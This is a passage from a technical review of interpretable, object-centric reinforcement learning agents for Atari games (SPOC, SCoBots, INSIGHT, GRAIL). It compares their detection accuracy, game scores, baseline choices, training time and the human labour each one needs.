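SPOC adds two training signals to SPACE, which Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity*. One uses motion. A program estimates the background, for example from the most common colour of each pixel over many frames, and treats whatever differs from it as a moving object. The detector then learns to place its boxes there, however few pixels the object has. The other signal uses continuity. It pulls together the appearance codes of the same object in consecutive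 frames and pushes apart those of different objects. SPOC averaged 77% on the same games, against 94% for RAM extraction. The OCAtari paper by Delfosse and colleagues lists the F1 scores by game:

| Game | SPACE | SPOC | RAM extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 24.5 | 70.5 | 90.1 |
| Carnival | 48.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 |
| Ms. Pacman | 0.4 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| Pong | 10.7 | 87.4 | 94.3 |
| River Raid | 45.0 | 76.6 | 95.7 |
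| Space Invaders | 87.5 | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| Tennis | 3.6 | 40.2 | 99.3 |

Performance varies widely between games, which the averages don't show. SPACE does well in Space Invaders, where most objects are aliens of similar size, but finds almost nothing in Ms. Pacman. Even SPOC fails in Tennis, which has a very small ball. RAM extraction scores lower than SPOC in Ms. Pacman partly because it also lists blinking ghosts.

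Poor object detection can prevent an agent from learning a game. In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained neural agents on object positions from an already trained SPACE model. After three million steps, the agents scored −20.6 in Pong, about the same as random play. Agents given positions from a better detector scored 19.7.

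### Training on noisy positions

In the SCoBot paper, Delfosse and colleagues tested how well agents tolerate detection errors by adding noise to the nearly perfect object lists read from the game's memory. They removed each object with a probability of 5% and shifted each coordinate of the rest by a random error with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, basing these amounts on SPOC's detection results. SCoBots trained on the noisy lists learned policies comparable to those learned from clean lists, with a noticeable loss only in Kangaroo. The paper shows the scores in a chart without exact numbers.

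The result is plausible in Pong. The measured distance between paddle and ball combines two position errors, so its error has a standard deviation of about 4.2 pixels. An agent that aimed the centre of its 16-pixel paddle at the ball from a single reading would be within 8 pixels about 94% of the time, and it gets a new reading at every step. Velocity estimates are affected more, because the same 4.2-pixel error can be as large as the distance the ball travels in one step.

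The paper doesn't explain the loss in Kangaroo. One possible cause is that the kangaroo has to stand at a ladder only 8 pixels wide before she can climb.

The test covered only the neural version of the SCoBot. Its result may not carry over to the decision tree that people read, because a tree changes its move abruptly at a threshold, while a network's output usually changes gradually with its inputs. The Kangaroo tree described earlier punches if the nearest monkey is less than 7 pixels to the right. If a monkey is 5 pixels away, the noisy reading will be 7 or more about a third of the time, and the tree will then follow a different branch.

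The artificial noise is also easier to handle than a real detector's errors. It is random, so a missing object usually reappears at the next step, and it never adds false objects or confuses one class with another. A real detector may miss a ball for many steps in a row because the ball is small, and the agent can't recover it by waiting. Delfosse and colleagues suggest adding a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines each new measurement with a prediction from the object's earlier movement.

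### A SCoBot trained from pixels

Grandien and colleagues built the first SCoBot with a learned detector in October 2024. They trained its parts one after another:

1. A random agent played each game, and 2,048 sequences of four frames from its play trained SPACE with SPOC's two extra signals.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the detected objects by appearance into as many groups as the game has classes.
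3. A tracker matched each object to the nearest one in the previous frame, which is necessary for computing velocities.
4. The usual formulas computed the relations, PPO trained a network on them, and ECLAIRE distilled the network into rules.

The detector learned without labels, but the system still took the number of classes and the names of the groups from OCAtari data. The researchers also used this data to pick the best of five trained detectors. For Pong and Boxing, they wrote a filter by hand that discards detections outside the area where objects move.

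Detection was best in Boxing and slightly worse in Pong, where the detector often missed the ball. In Skiing, it found and correctly named only about four of every five objects, and it labelled many trees as the skier. Grandien and colleagues went on to train agents only in Pong and Boxing, because Skiing's delayed reward makes it hard to learn even with good data. They compared agents that used the detector with agents that used OCAtari's data:

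| Game and relations | Network, memory | Network, detector | Rules, memory | Rules, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, all relations | 17.4 | 16.8 | 4.8 | −7.6 |
| Pong, pruned relations | 19.0 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Boxing, all relations | 93.0 | 65.0 | 91.2 | 51.8 |
| Boxing, pruned relations | 78.8 | 39.8 | 67.2 | 37.8 |

In Pong, the network performed almost as well with the learned detector as with perfect object data. The rules also did well with pruned relations, scoring 14.4 compared with 16.4 for the pixel agent in the SCoBot paper. In Boxing, the best agent with a detector scored 65.0 and the best set of rules scored 51.8, compared with 90.3 for the pixel agent.

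Surprisingly, the game with the best detection had the larger loss. The F1 test counts an object as found if its centre is roughly right, but a boxing agent needs more precise positions to tell whether the opponent is within reach. A boxer's outline also changes when he punches. The tracker can fail when two objects overlap for several frames, and boxers are often that close together. The paper does not test these explanations and attributes the loss to errors that accumulate from one part of the system to the next.

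These scores come from one training run per setting, so differences of one or two points in Pong mean little, but the gap in Boxing is too large to dismiss for that reason. The final policy is also less readable than a SCoBot's tree. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that ECLAIRE produced many rules with long conditions, and that rules for different moves can apply at once.

### INSIGHT: learning coordinates together with the policy

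The detector in that system is trained only before the agent starts to play, so the reward can't train it to prioritize a ball over a tree. INSIGHT, Luo and colleagues' method, keeps training the detector while the agent learns the game.

Two general-purpose vision models label the frames used to train the perception network. The researchers first train an ordinary pixel agent for 10 million steps and record 10,000 frames near the end, when it plays well enough to reach later stages. FastSAM, a model that outlines objects in any image, processes every tenth frame, and DeAot, a tracking model, follows the outlined objects through the frames in between. A small convolutional network then learns to predict which objects are present, where they are and how large they are from the four most recent frames.

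The labels matched OCAtari's lists well in Pong (an F1 of 97.5%) and Space Invaders (86.5%), but the F1 was only 46.5% in Ms. Pacman. The two models found 98% of the objects OCAtari lists there, but also outlined many other things.

Two policies then train at the same time. A neural policy, which reads the detector's internal features, plays the game and learns with PPO. The other policy reads only the object coordinates and learns to copy the neural policy's move probabilities. It is built from additions, multiplications, squares and cubes, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights toward zero, so that people can write it out as equations. The quantity that training minimises is

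loss = PPO loss + copying error + 0.001 × size of the equations + 2 × detection error

The last term keeps the coordinates close to the labels while the other terms adapt the detector to the game.

Luo and colleagues ran three training runs of 10 million steps on each of nine games, and compared INSIGHT with a neural agent of the same architecture. They also measured how far the predicted coordinates were from the labels, as a percentage of the screen's width or height. The table gives this error for the objects that the equations use, once for a detector that stayed frozen during play and once for the full method:

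| Game | Neural agent, score | INSIGHT, score | Error, frozen detector | Error, INSIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 20.9 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Beam Rider | 3,868 | 3,828 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 677 | 844 | 12.2 | 6.7 |
| Q*bert | 17,879 | 16,979 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,185 | 1,233 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| Seaquest | 1,805 | 2,666 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Breakout | 260 | 410 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Freeway | 28.7 | 32.7 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
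| Ms. Pacman | 2,737 | 3,043 | 6.8 | 4.3 |

INSIGHT scored about as well as the neural agent or better, though some scores varied widely between runs. Agents with a frozen detector generally scored lower. In eight of the nine games, training with the reward also made the coordinates more accurate for the objects that mattered to the policy. Accuracy across all objects fell slightly in most games, which suggests that the detector improved on useful objects at the expense of the rest. These accuracy comparisons are somewhat imprecise because the set of useful objects apparently depends on each agent's final equations.

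The equations are too long for a person to read easily. One of the Pong expressions that determine when the paddle stays still has 21 terms and a constant, and many of the terms are products of paddle heights from different frames. Luo and colleagues therefore have GPT-4 describe the equations. It receives them along with an explanation of the game and the meaning of each variable. It works out how the inputs affect the intermediate results and how those affect the moves, then writes a summary. To explain a single move, it also receives the current coordinates and the gradients, which measure how strongly each coordinate affects the move's probability.

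In the Pong example, GPT-4 identified the influential variables correctly, but Luo and colleagues found some of its claims about when the agent moves up unconvincing. It also got the movement of the agent's paddle wrong, possibly because the predicted coordinates jitter. But it did point out that the chosen move was more sensitive to the enemy's paddle than to the ball. Delfosse and colleagues, a separate research group, found the same shortcut in a decision tree, whereas Luo and colleagues used learned coordinates and a different kind of policy. The equations support GPT-4's explanation of the shortcut. In one expression for moving down, no term for the ball's height has a weight above 0.15, while one term for the enemy's height has a weight of −2.8.

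Nobody has measured how often such explanations are right. A fluent but wrong description of an equation may also persuade a reader who would have found the error by working through the equation.

### GRAIL: learning what a relation means

INSIGHT learns where objects are, whereas *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) keeps OCAtari's object lists and learns what relations such as "left of" mean. It builds on BlendRL, which combines logic rules with a neural network and needs a hand-written function for every condition in its rules.

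The best definition of a spatial relation such as "left of" depends on the game. In Kangaroo, being to the left of a ladder is useful only if the kangaroo is on the same platform. In Seaquest, a submarine can be to the left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, the agent has to compare its position with the gap between the next two flags before it reaches them.

GRAIL uses a small neural network for each relation. The inputs are the horizontal and vertical offsets between the player and the object, and the output is a degree of truth between 0 and 1. If this network learned from the reward alone, nothing would stop it from swapping "left" and "right", since the agent could play just as well with the labels reversed. A language model, either GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet, therefore writes a simple Python function for each relation as a guide. During training, the software compares the network with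 this function at 49 × 49 offsets and penalises disagreement:

loss = BlendRL loss + (1 − γ × t/T) × c × disagreement

Here c sets the strength of the guidance, t is the current training step, and T is the total number of steps. The guidance falls to zero by the end of training when γ = 1 and stays constant when γ = 0.

Training has two stages. In the first, the agent uses only its logic rules, with fixed weights, in versions of the games without enemies, and earns rewards only for major goals such as reaching the joey. In the second, the learned relations stay fixed while a new neural policy learns to play the full game alongside the rules. The average scores after the first stage in Kangaroo and Seaquest were:

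| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on pixels | 1,045 | 453 |
| GPT-4o's functions, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude's functions, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned relations, no guidance | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 | 981 |
| Functions written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |

In Kangaroo, the agent needed both the guidance and the learning, and with both it scored nearly as well as with the experts' functions. In Seaquest, relations learned without the guidance scored about as well as those learned with it. The differences in Skiing were also small. GRAIL scored −5,253 with GPT-4o and −5,021 with Claude, while the language models' unchanged functions scored −5,171 and −5,388. The figures for the experts' functions come from the earlier BlendRL paper, so the conditions may have differed.

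In the full games, a higher score again did not mean that an agent was pursuing the intended goal. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest score (8,155), but it reached the joey only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times for BlendRL with the experts' functions. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest score (4,706) but never rescued all six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o did so about once per episode.

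### When a concept no longer matches its name

Shindo and colleagues plotted the learned relations as heat maps and found that some did not match their names. In several Kangaroo agents, "left of ladder" was true when the player was beside a ladder on a different platform. "On ladder" tended to be true near the top platform even when the ladder was further down, probably because reaching the top earned a very large reward. Someone reading the rule "go right if left of a ladder" would misunderstand when such an agent goes right. These mismatches mostly occurred when the guidance was too weak.

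Stronger guidance could also discourage useful changes to the relations. In Kangaroo, agents completed more goals as their relations moved away from the language model's definitions. Some of these changes were useful, such as learning that "left of ladder" requires being on the same platform. But the disagreement term penalizes both sensible refinements and relations that have come to mean something else, so people still have to inspect the heat maps to tell them apart.

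A learned concept can also match its name most of the time but carry extra information, like the learned "distance to ball" in the earlier example, which also rose when an enemy was near. Researchers call this leakage. It can arise when the network that computes a concept receives more information than the concept should contain and is trained on the final result. Koh and colleagues' X-ray model showed a likely symptom when it got worse after people substituted correct concept values, evidently because its second half had learned to rely on errors in the predicted values. In the SCoBot paper, Delfosse and colleagues call learning object concepts without strong supervision a "tricky and open issue". The work they cite on it includes GlanceNets, a design described as "leak-proof" in its paper's title.

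Leakage would undermine the Pong repair. If the ball is hard to see, a network could estimate its height from the enemy's paddle. Deleting the enemy from the object list would then no longer remove the enemy's influence, and a person reading the tree would find only sensible tests on the ball. A SCoBot's fixed formulas can't prevent this, because the ball position they subtract would already depend on the enemy's paddle.

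The three systems differ in how exposed they are:

- **Grandien and colleagues' SCoBot** trains its detector without any reward, so the game score can't push extra information into the positions. The detector can still make mistakes, such as calling a tree a skier.
- **INSIGHT** trains its detector on the whole screen and partly on the reward, so it has both the means and the incentive to leak. Luo and colleagues were aware of one route. They remove the coordinates of absent objects, because the equations would otherwise exploit them and become harder to interpret.
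- **GRAIL** gives each relation only the offsets between two objects, so "left of ladder" can't carry information about a monkey. Its meaning can still drift, and its degree of truth can also encode how far away the ladder is.

None of these projects measured leakage directly. The nearest evidence is INSIGHT's coordinate errors. In Freeway, the coordinates used in its equations were off by an average of 14.8% of the screen, about 24 pixels horizontally or 31 vertically, yet the agent scored 32.7 and beat the neural agent. In Breakout, training with the reward raised the error from 2.5% to 5.4%, but the agent still outscored the neural agent. The coordinates these policies use are therefore poor measurements of object positions. This doesn't prove leakage, since the labels come from FastSAM and DeAot and may be wrong, and a policy may not need precise positions.

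A more direct test would replace a trained INSIGHT agent's predicted coordinates with the true ones from the game's memory. If its score fell, the policy must have been relying on something in the predictions besides the objects' positions. Researchers could also freeze the enemy's paddle, as in LazyEnemy, and check whether the estimate of the ball's height becomes less accurate.

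## What readability costs in score, computation and labour

A SCoBot that reads OCAtari's object lists avoids most of these perception errors, so its scores give a better idea of how much the rest of the design lowers performance. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as pixel agents in all nine games they tested, but that conclusion depends heavily on the choice of pixel agents.

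### The scores in nine games

They trained every agent with PPO for 20 million frames, three times per game from different random seeds. They tested each agent every 500,000 frames, kept its best version and played 20 new episodes with it, so each average below covers 60 episodes. The number in brackets is the human-normalised score. The guided agent's score in Kangaroo, for example, is 100 × (4,050 − 52) / (3,035 − 52) = 134.

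| Game | Unguided SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Pixel agent, v5 | Pixel agent, v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 (59) | 5,043 (58) | 2,127 (23) | 10,433 (123) |
| Bowling | 107 (61) | 137 (83) | 102 (57) | 51 (21) |
| Boxing | 97.1 (2,310) | 69.0 (1,640) | 90.3 (2,148) | 99.5 (2,367) |
| Freeway | 32.8 (111) | 32.9 (111) | 33.6 (114) | 33.6 (114) |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 (91) | 4,050 (134) | 790 (25) | 13,297 (444) |
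| Pong | 17.2 (107) | 17.5 (108) | 16.4 (105) | 20.9 (118) |
| Seaquest | 1,055 (5) | 2,411 (12) | 837 (4) | 1,262 (6) |
| Skiing | −23,004 (−46) | −6,530 (83) | −23,004 (−46) | −22,983 (−46) |
| Tennis | 2.4 (169) | 0.0 (154) | −0.9 (148) | −1.2 (146) |
| Median of the nine | (91) | (108) | (57) | (118) |

v4 and v5 are two versions of the game environment, and the SCoBots trained only on v5. Compared with the v5 pixel agents, the guided SCoBots scored higher in seven games and lower in Boxing and Freeway. Some of these differences are too small to matter, such as 17.5 against 16.4 in Pong, where the three training runs varied by more than a point and a half around each average. The clear gains are in Asterix, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing. In Seaquest, the guided SCoBot collected almost three times as many points as the pixel agent, but both were far below the human reference of 20,182.

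The normalised Tennis scores look impressive because the human reference score is a loss (−8.3). The guided SCoBot averaged exactly 0.0, with no variation between training runs. An agent that played out its points would be very unlikely to draw every time, so the SCoBot had probably learned to avoid losing by preventing points from being decided.

Delfosse and colleagues list five games in which SCoBots outperform pixel agents: Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis. This list matches the results of the unguided agents, since it includes Boxing, where the guided agent lost to the pixel agent, and omits Skiing, where only the guided agent did well. The claim that SCoBots are "at least on par" with pixel agents in every game holds for the unguided SCoBots, apart from a small deficit in Freeway, but not for the guided ones.

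### Why the baseline decides the verdict

The guided SCoBots score higher than the v4 pixel agents in four games and lower in five. Switching from the v5 to the v4 pixel agents raises the median pixel score from 57 to 118, and the SCoBots go from clearly better to slightly worse. Nearly all of this reversal comes from Asterix and Kangaroo. In Kangaroo, the same pixel network with the same learning method scored almost 17 times as much on v4 as on v5.

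The v4 and v5 runs differ in three ways. On v5, the emulator repeats the agent's previous move 25% of the time and holds each move for five frames instead of four. For both pixel agents and SCoBots, only the v4 runs used reward clipping, which turns every reward into +1, 0 or −1 during training.

No experiment separates these three changes, but the random repeats are probably not the main cause. In the 2025 study that tested people and agents on changed Atari games, pixel agents trained with the same 25% repeat rule scored 13,525 in the ordinary Kangaroo, though they had ten times as many frames and a larger network.

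The lack of reward clipping is a more likely cause. PPO trains the network to predict future reward and penalises the square of the error, so a prediction that is off by 200 points counts 40,000 times as much as one that is off by 1. In a pixel agent, predicting reward and choosing moves usually share convolutional layers, and large prediction errors can swamp what those layers learn about choosing moves. A SCoBot seems less affected because it uses a separate small network for each job. However, clipping also prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones, which may be why the v4 pixel agents did worse in Bowling.

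Delfosse and colleagues also gave the SCoBots a learning rate of 0.001, which they call "slightly increased" although it is four times that of the pixel agents. The pixel agents kept the default settings, which earlier researchers had chosen for clipped rewards on v4. The comparison is fair in that both kinds of agent played the same v5 games for the same number of frames, but only the SCoBots had their settings adjusted. The description of the pixel agents is also inconsistent. They receive four stacked frames according to the main text, but the v4 runs used no stacking according to the appendix.

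The newer JAXtari experiments come closer to a like-for-like comparison because Delfosse and colleagues used identical PPO settings for both kinds of input, including the learning rate and the number of parallel games. Nobody has yet trained SCoBots, with their relations and trees, under similarly matched settings.

### What guidance and the tree each cost

In Boxing, guidance lowered the score from 97.1 to 69.0, well below the pixel agent's 90.3. Pruning had removed previous positions and velocities, which may explain the drop. The paper is unclear about which columns of its score table come from trees and which from neural networks, so the drop may also come from using a tree.

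A caption in the main text describes "SCoBots" as guided decision trees and the versions without guidance as neural baselines. If the score table uses the names in the same way, its guided column shows trees and its unguided column shows networks, so the gap in Boxing would reflect both pruning and copying a network into a tree. But the appendix uses the same two names for its learning curves, which can only come from networks because PPO does not train the trees. The evaluation procedure also includes regular tests during training, which suits networks better. It is therefore unclear from the published scores whether the readable version of a SCoBot matches a pixel agent.

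If the table does show network scores, the loss from copying the network into a tree must be added. Grandien and colleagues, using a different copying method, found such losses ranged from under two points in Boxing to nearly 13 in Pong. Their Boxing network also lost about 14 points after pruning, so pruning alone can lower the score.

Results from outside Atari suggest that how much score is lost by replacing a network with a tree depends on the task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) used Kohler and colleagues' method to copy trained networks into trees with a maximum size of 1,024. In five of seven standard control tasks, the tree scored about as well as its network, for example 488 against 500 in cart-pole. In a spacecraft-landing task, it beat its network (233 against 149). The exception was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where the tree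 scored 5,023 and the network 8,898, a loss of 44%. The robot needs several continuous motor forces at once, whereas a tree can output only as many different commands as it has leaves. Atari has at most 18 joystick actions, so this difficulty does not arise there.

### Pixel agents with more training

A standard 20-million-frame run is short for a pixel agent. In the 2025 study, pixel agents trained with PPO for 200 million frames. The table gives average scores in the unchanged versions of nine of the 17 games. "Beginners" are the study's paid participants, and the object-list agent is a neural network that reads the list directly.

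| Game | Random play | Beginners | SCoBot | Object-list network | Pixel agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 2 | 115 | 116 | 357 | 1,052 |
| Asterix | 219 | 1,358 | 883 | 733 | 8,588 |
| Bank Heist | 13 | 269 | 720 | 1,163 | 1,062 |
| Bowling | 63 | 110 | 51 | 99 | 67 |
| Breakout | 1 | 8 | 21 | 38 | 391 |
| Ms. Pacman | 244 | 997 | 3,620 | 4,583 | 7,225 |
| Seaquest | 70 | 2,626 | 293 | 293 | 1,836 |
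| Space Invaders | 138 | 238 | 335 | 278 | 1,406 |
| StarGunner | 675 | 2,436 | 11,550 | 10,166 | 29,288 |

Across all 17 games, the SCoBot beat the pixel agent only in Frostbite (1,931 against 301). It came close in Pong and Freeway, and got less than half the pixel agent's score in nine games. These results are very different from those in the 2024 table.

Part of the gap comes from the SCoBots themselves. In all seven games that appear in both studies, the 2025 SCoBots scored lower than either kind of SCoBot did in 2024. In Asterix, the score fell from about 5,000 to 883. The 2025 researchers got these agents from the SCoBot developers and did not report how long these particular agents were trained. The published SCoBots were trained on 20 million frames, a tenth of what the pixel agents had. The comparison therefore mixes differences in design with differences in training time, and possibly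 with poorly trained agents.

More training alone is unlikely to close the gap in a game like Breakout. Agents given each class of object as a separate picture scored 371 after only 40 million frames of training, close to the pixel agent's 391. The SCoBot scored 21, and the network given the object list scored 38, although it uses neither relations nor a tree. Most of the loss in Breakout therefore seems to come from replacing the picture with a list of coordinates, and the readable policy seems to add little. A picture shows directly which bricks are still standing, and this is harder for a network to recover from a long row of numbers.

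The SCoBot and the object-list network also scored about the same in several other games, such as Seaquest, Space Invaders and StarGunner. But in Amidar and Bank Heist the SCoBot scored well below the object-list network, so relations, pruning or the tree seem to lower the score there.

### Training time

SCoBots can be cheap to train because their networks are tiny, but they need extra computation before the network sees anything. Delfosse and colleagues timed all three kinds of agent on one computer with a consumer graphics card, an RTX 2080 Ti. The table gives hours and minutes per training run:

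| Game | Guided SCoBot | Pixel agent | Unguided SCoBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 7:08 | 8:07 | 12:12 |
| Bowling | 7:17 | 11:13 | 8:20 |
| Boxing | 7:26 | 11:20 | 7:32 |
| Freeway | 7:34 | 11:13 | 9:44 |
| Kangaroo | 6:01 | 10:43 | 21:21 |
| Pong | 5:42 | 10:55 | 7:41 |
| Seaquest | 8:53 | 10:51 | 25:12 |
| Skiing | 7:02 | 10:37 | 8:38 |
| Tennis | 11:19 | 12:08 | 11:25 |
| Mean | 7:35 | 10:47 | 12:27 |

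Guided SCoBots trained faster than pixel agents in every game. Unguided ones were faster in six of the nine games, but Asterix, Kangaroo and Seaquest made them slower on average. The difference between games comes from the number of objects, because the software computes the relations for all pairs of objects one after another. Pruning saved only six minutes in Boxing, which has two fighters, but more than 15 hours in Kangaroo, which has platforms, ladders, monkeys and coconuts.

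The Seaquest times give a rough idea of how much of a run the relations can take up. The guided agent, which uses no relations according to the published list of concepts, needed 8 hours and 53 minutes. The unguided agent needed 16 hours and 19 minutes more. If the list is complete, about two thirds of the unguided run went into computing relations and handling the longer input.

Better software would remove most of this overhead. Delfosse and colleagues suggest moving the calculation to the graphics processor, where it could run for many pairs at once. But pixel agents benefit from better software too. Those in the 2025 study took four to six hours for 200 million frames on a data-centre graphics card, processing about 20 times as many frames per hour as the 2024 pixel runs. The three hours that guided SCoBots save on average are minor by comparison, and specific to one computer and one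 program. The paper also does not state whether the times include the distillation into a tree.

Reading an agent, correcting it and testing the correction requires several training runs. One corrected Pong agent takes 5 hours and 42 minutes to train, and three runs, the minimum for seeing how much the results vary, take about 17 hours. Delfosse and colleagues estimate that the whole project took about 1,200 processor and graphics-card hours.

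### The work people do

The paper reports machine time to the minute but gives no figure for human working time, which may be the greater burden. A pixel agent needs very little human work. The researchers trained the same network with the same settings on all nine games, and though it did worse than random play in Skiing, nobody had to define objects such as paddles or monkeys for it.

Someone has to write an object extractor for each game a SCoBot plays. OCAtari provides extractors for dozens of games, but anyone applying the method to a game outside that collection has to write a new one. The relations take less work, because formulas such as distance and velocity apply to any game with moving objects.

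Pruning, by contrast, takes a new set of decisions for each game. The published table of concepts lists 13 choices per game about properties and relations, and up to 18 more about joystick moves. A person who knows the game can make them in a few minutes, but checking them takes much longer. Testing each of the 13 choices by reversing it and training three agents would take 39 runs. At 7 hours 35 minutes per run, that is about 296 hours, or 12 days on one machine. The same check would take hours in JAXtari, where object agents train in minutes, though those agents compute no relations. Such a check could have shown which of the removals in Boxing hurt performance.

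Added rewards are the most specialised work. The Kangaroo reward has to know which floor the mother is on, and the code calculates this from her vertical position y and her height h:

floor = (y − h − 16) / 48, rounded up

In the frame described earlier, y is 141 and h is 24, so the result is 101 / 48 = 2.1, which rounds up to 3, the lowest floor. The 16, the 48 and the direction that the code rewards on each floor all come from one game's screen layout and don't carry over to other games. Skiing needed two attempts at a reward, and the failure of the first became clear only after a full training run.

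Delfosse and colleagues describe this guidance as minimal. That is fair for Pong, where the repair deletes one object. For Kangaroo and Skiing, the added code contains much of the solution, so the guided agents' higher scores there come from human knowledge as well as from readable concepts. Language models can write some of this code, as Kaufmann and colleagues showed with reward functions for pixel agents, but somebody still has to watch the agent play and decide whether it does what people wanted.

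### Games that objects do not describe

None of the nine games in the 2024 comparison takes place in a maze. Delfosse and colleagues name mazes as a limit of the approach, and OCAtari's object lists leave out maze walls.

They suggest adding path-finding methods such as A*, which searches a map for the shortest route between two points. The length of that route would be a good relational concept, because "the ghost is 12 steps away" is as easy to understand as a distance in pixels. But the agent would first need a map of the corridors, and the software would have to search for a route to each ghost at every step, in addition to a calculation that is already slow in crowded games.

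A SCoBot can still do reasonably well in a maze that never changes. In the 2025 study, it reached half the pixel agent's score in Ms. Pacman and about two thirds in Bank Heist, but only a ninth in Amidar. In a different Ms. Pacman maze, its score fell from 3,620 to 90.

Ms. Pacman also shows why pruning choices don't transfer between games. All nine guided agents had lost their colour information, which does no harm in Pong, but in Ms. Pacman colour distinguishes the ghosts the player can eat from the ones that kill her. The right set of concepts can even change within a game when later stages introduce new kinds of objects, so someone who prunes after watching only the first stage may remove a concept the agent will need later.
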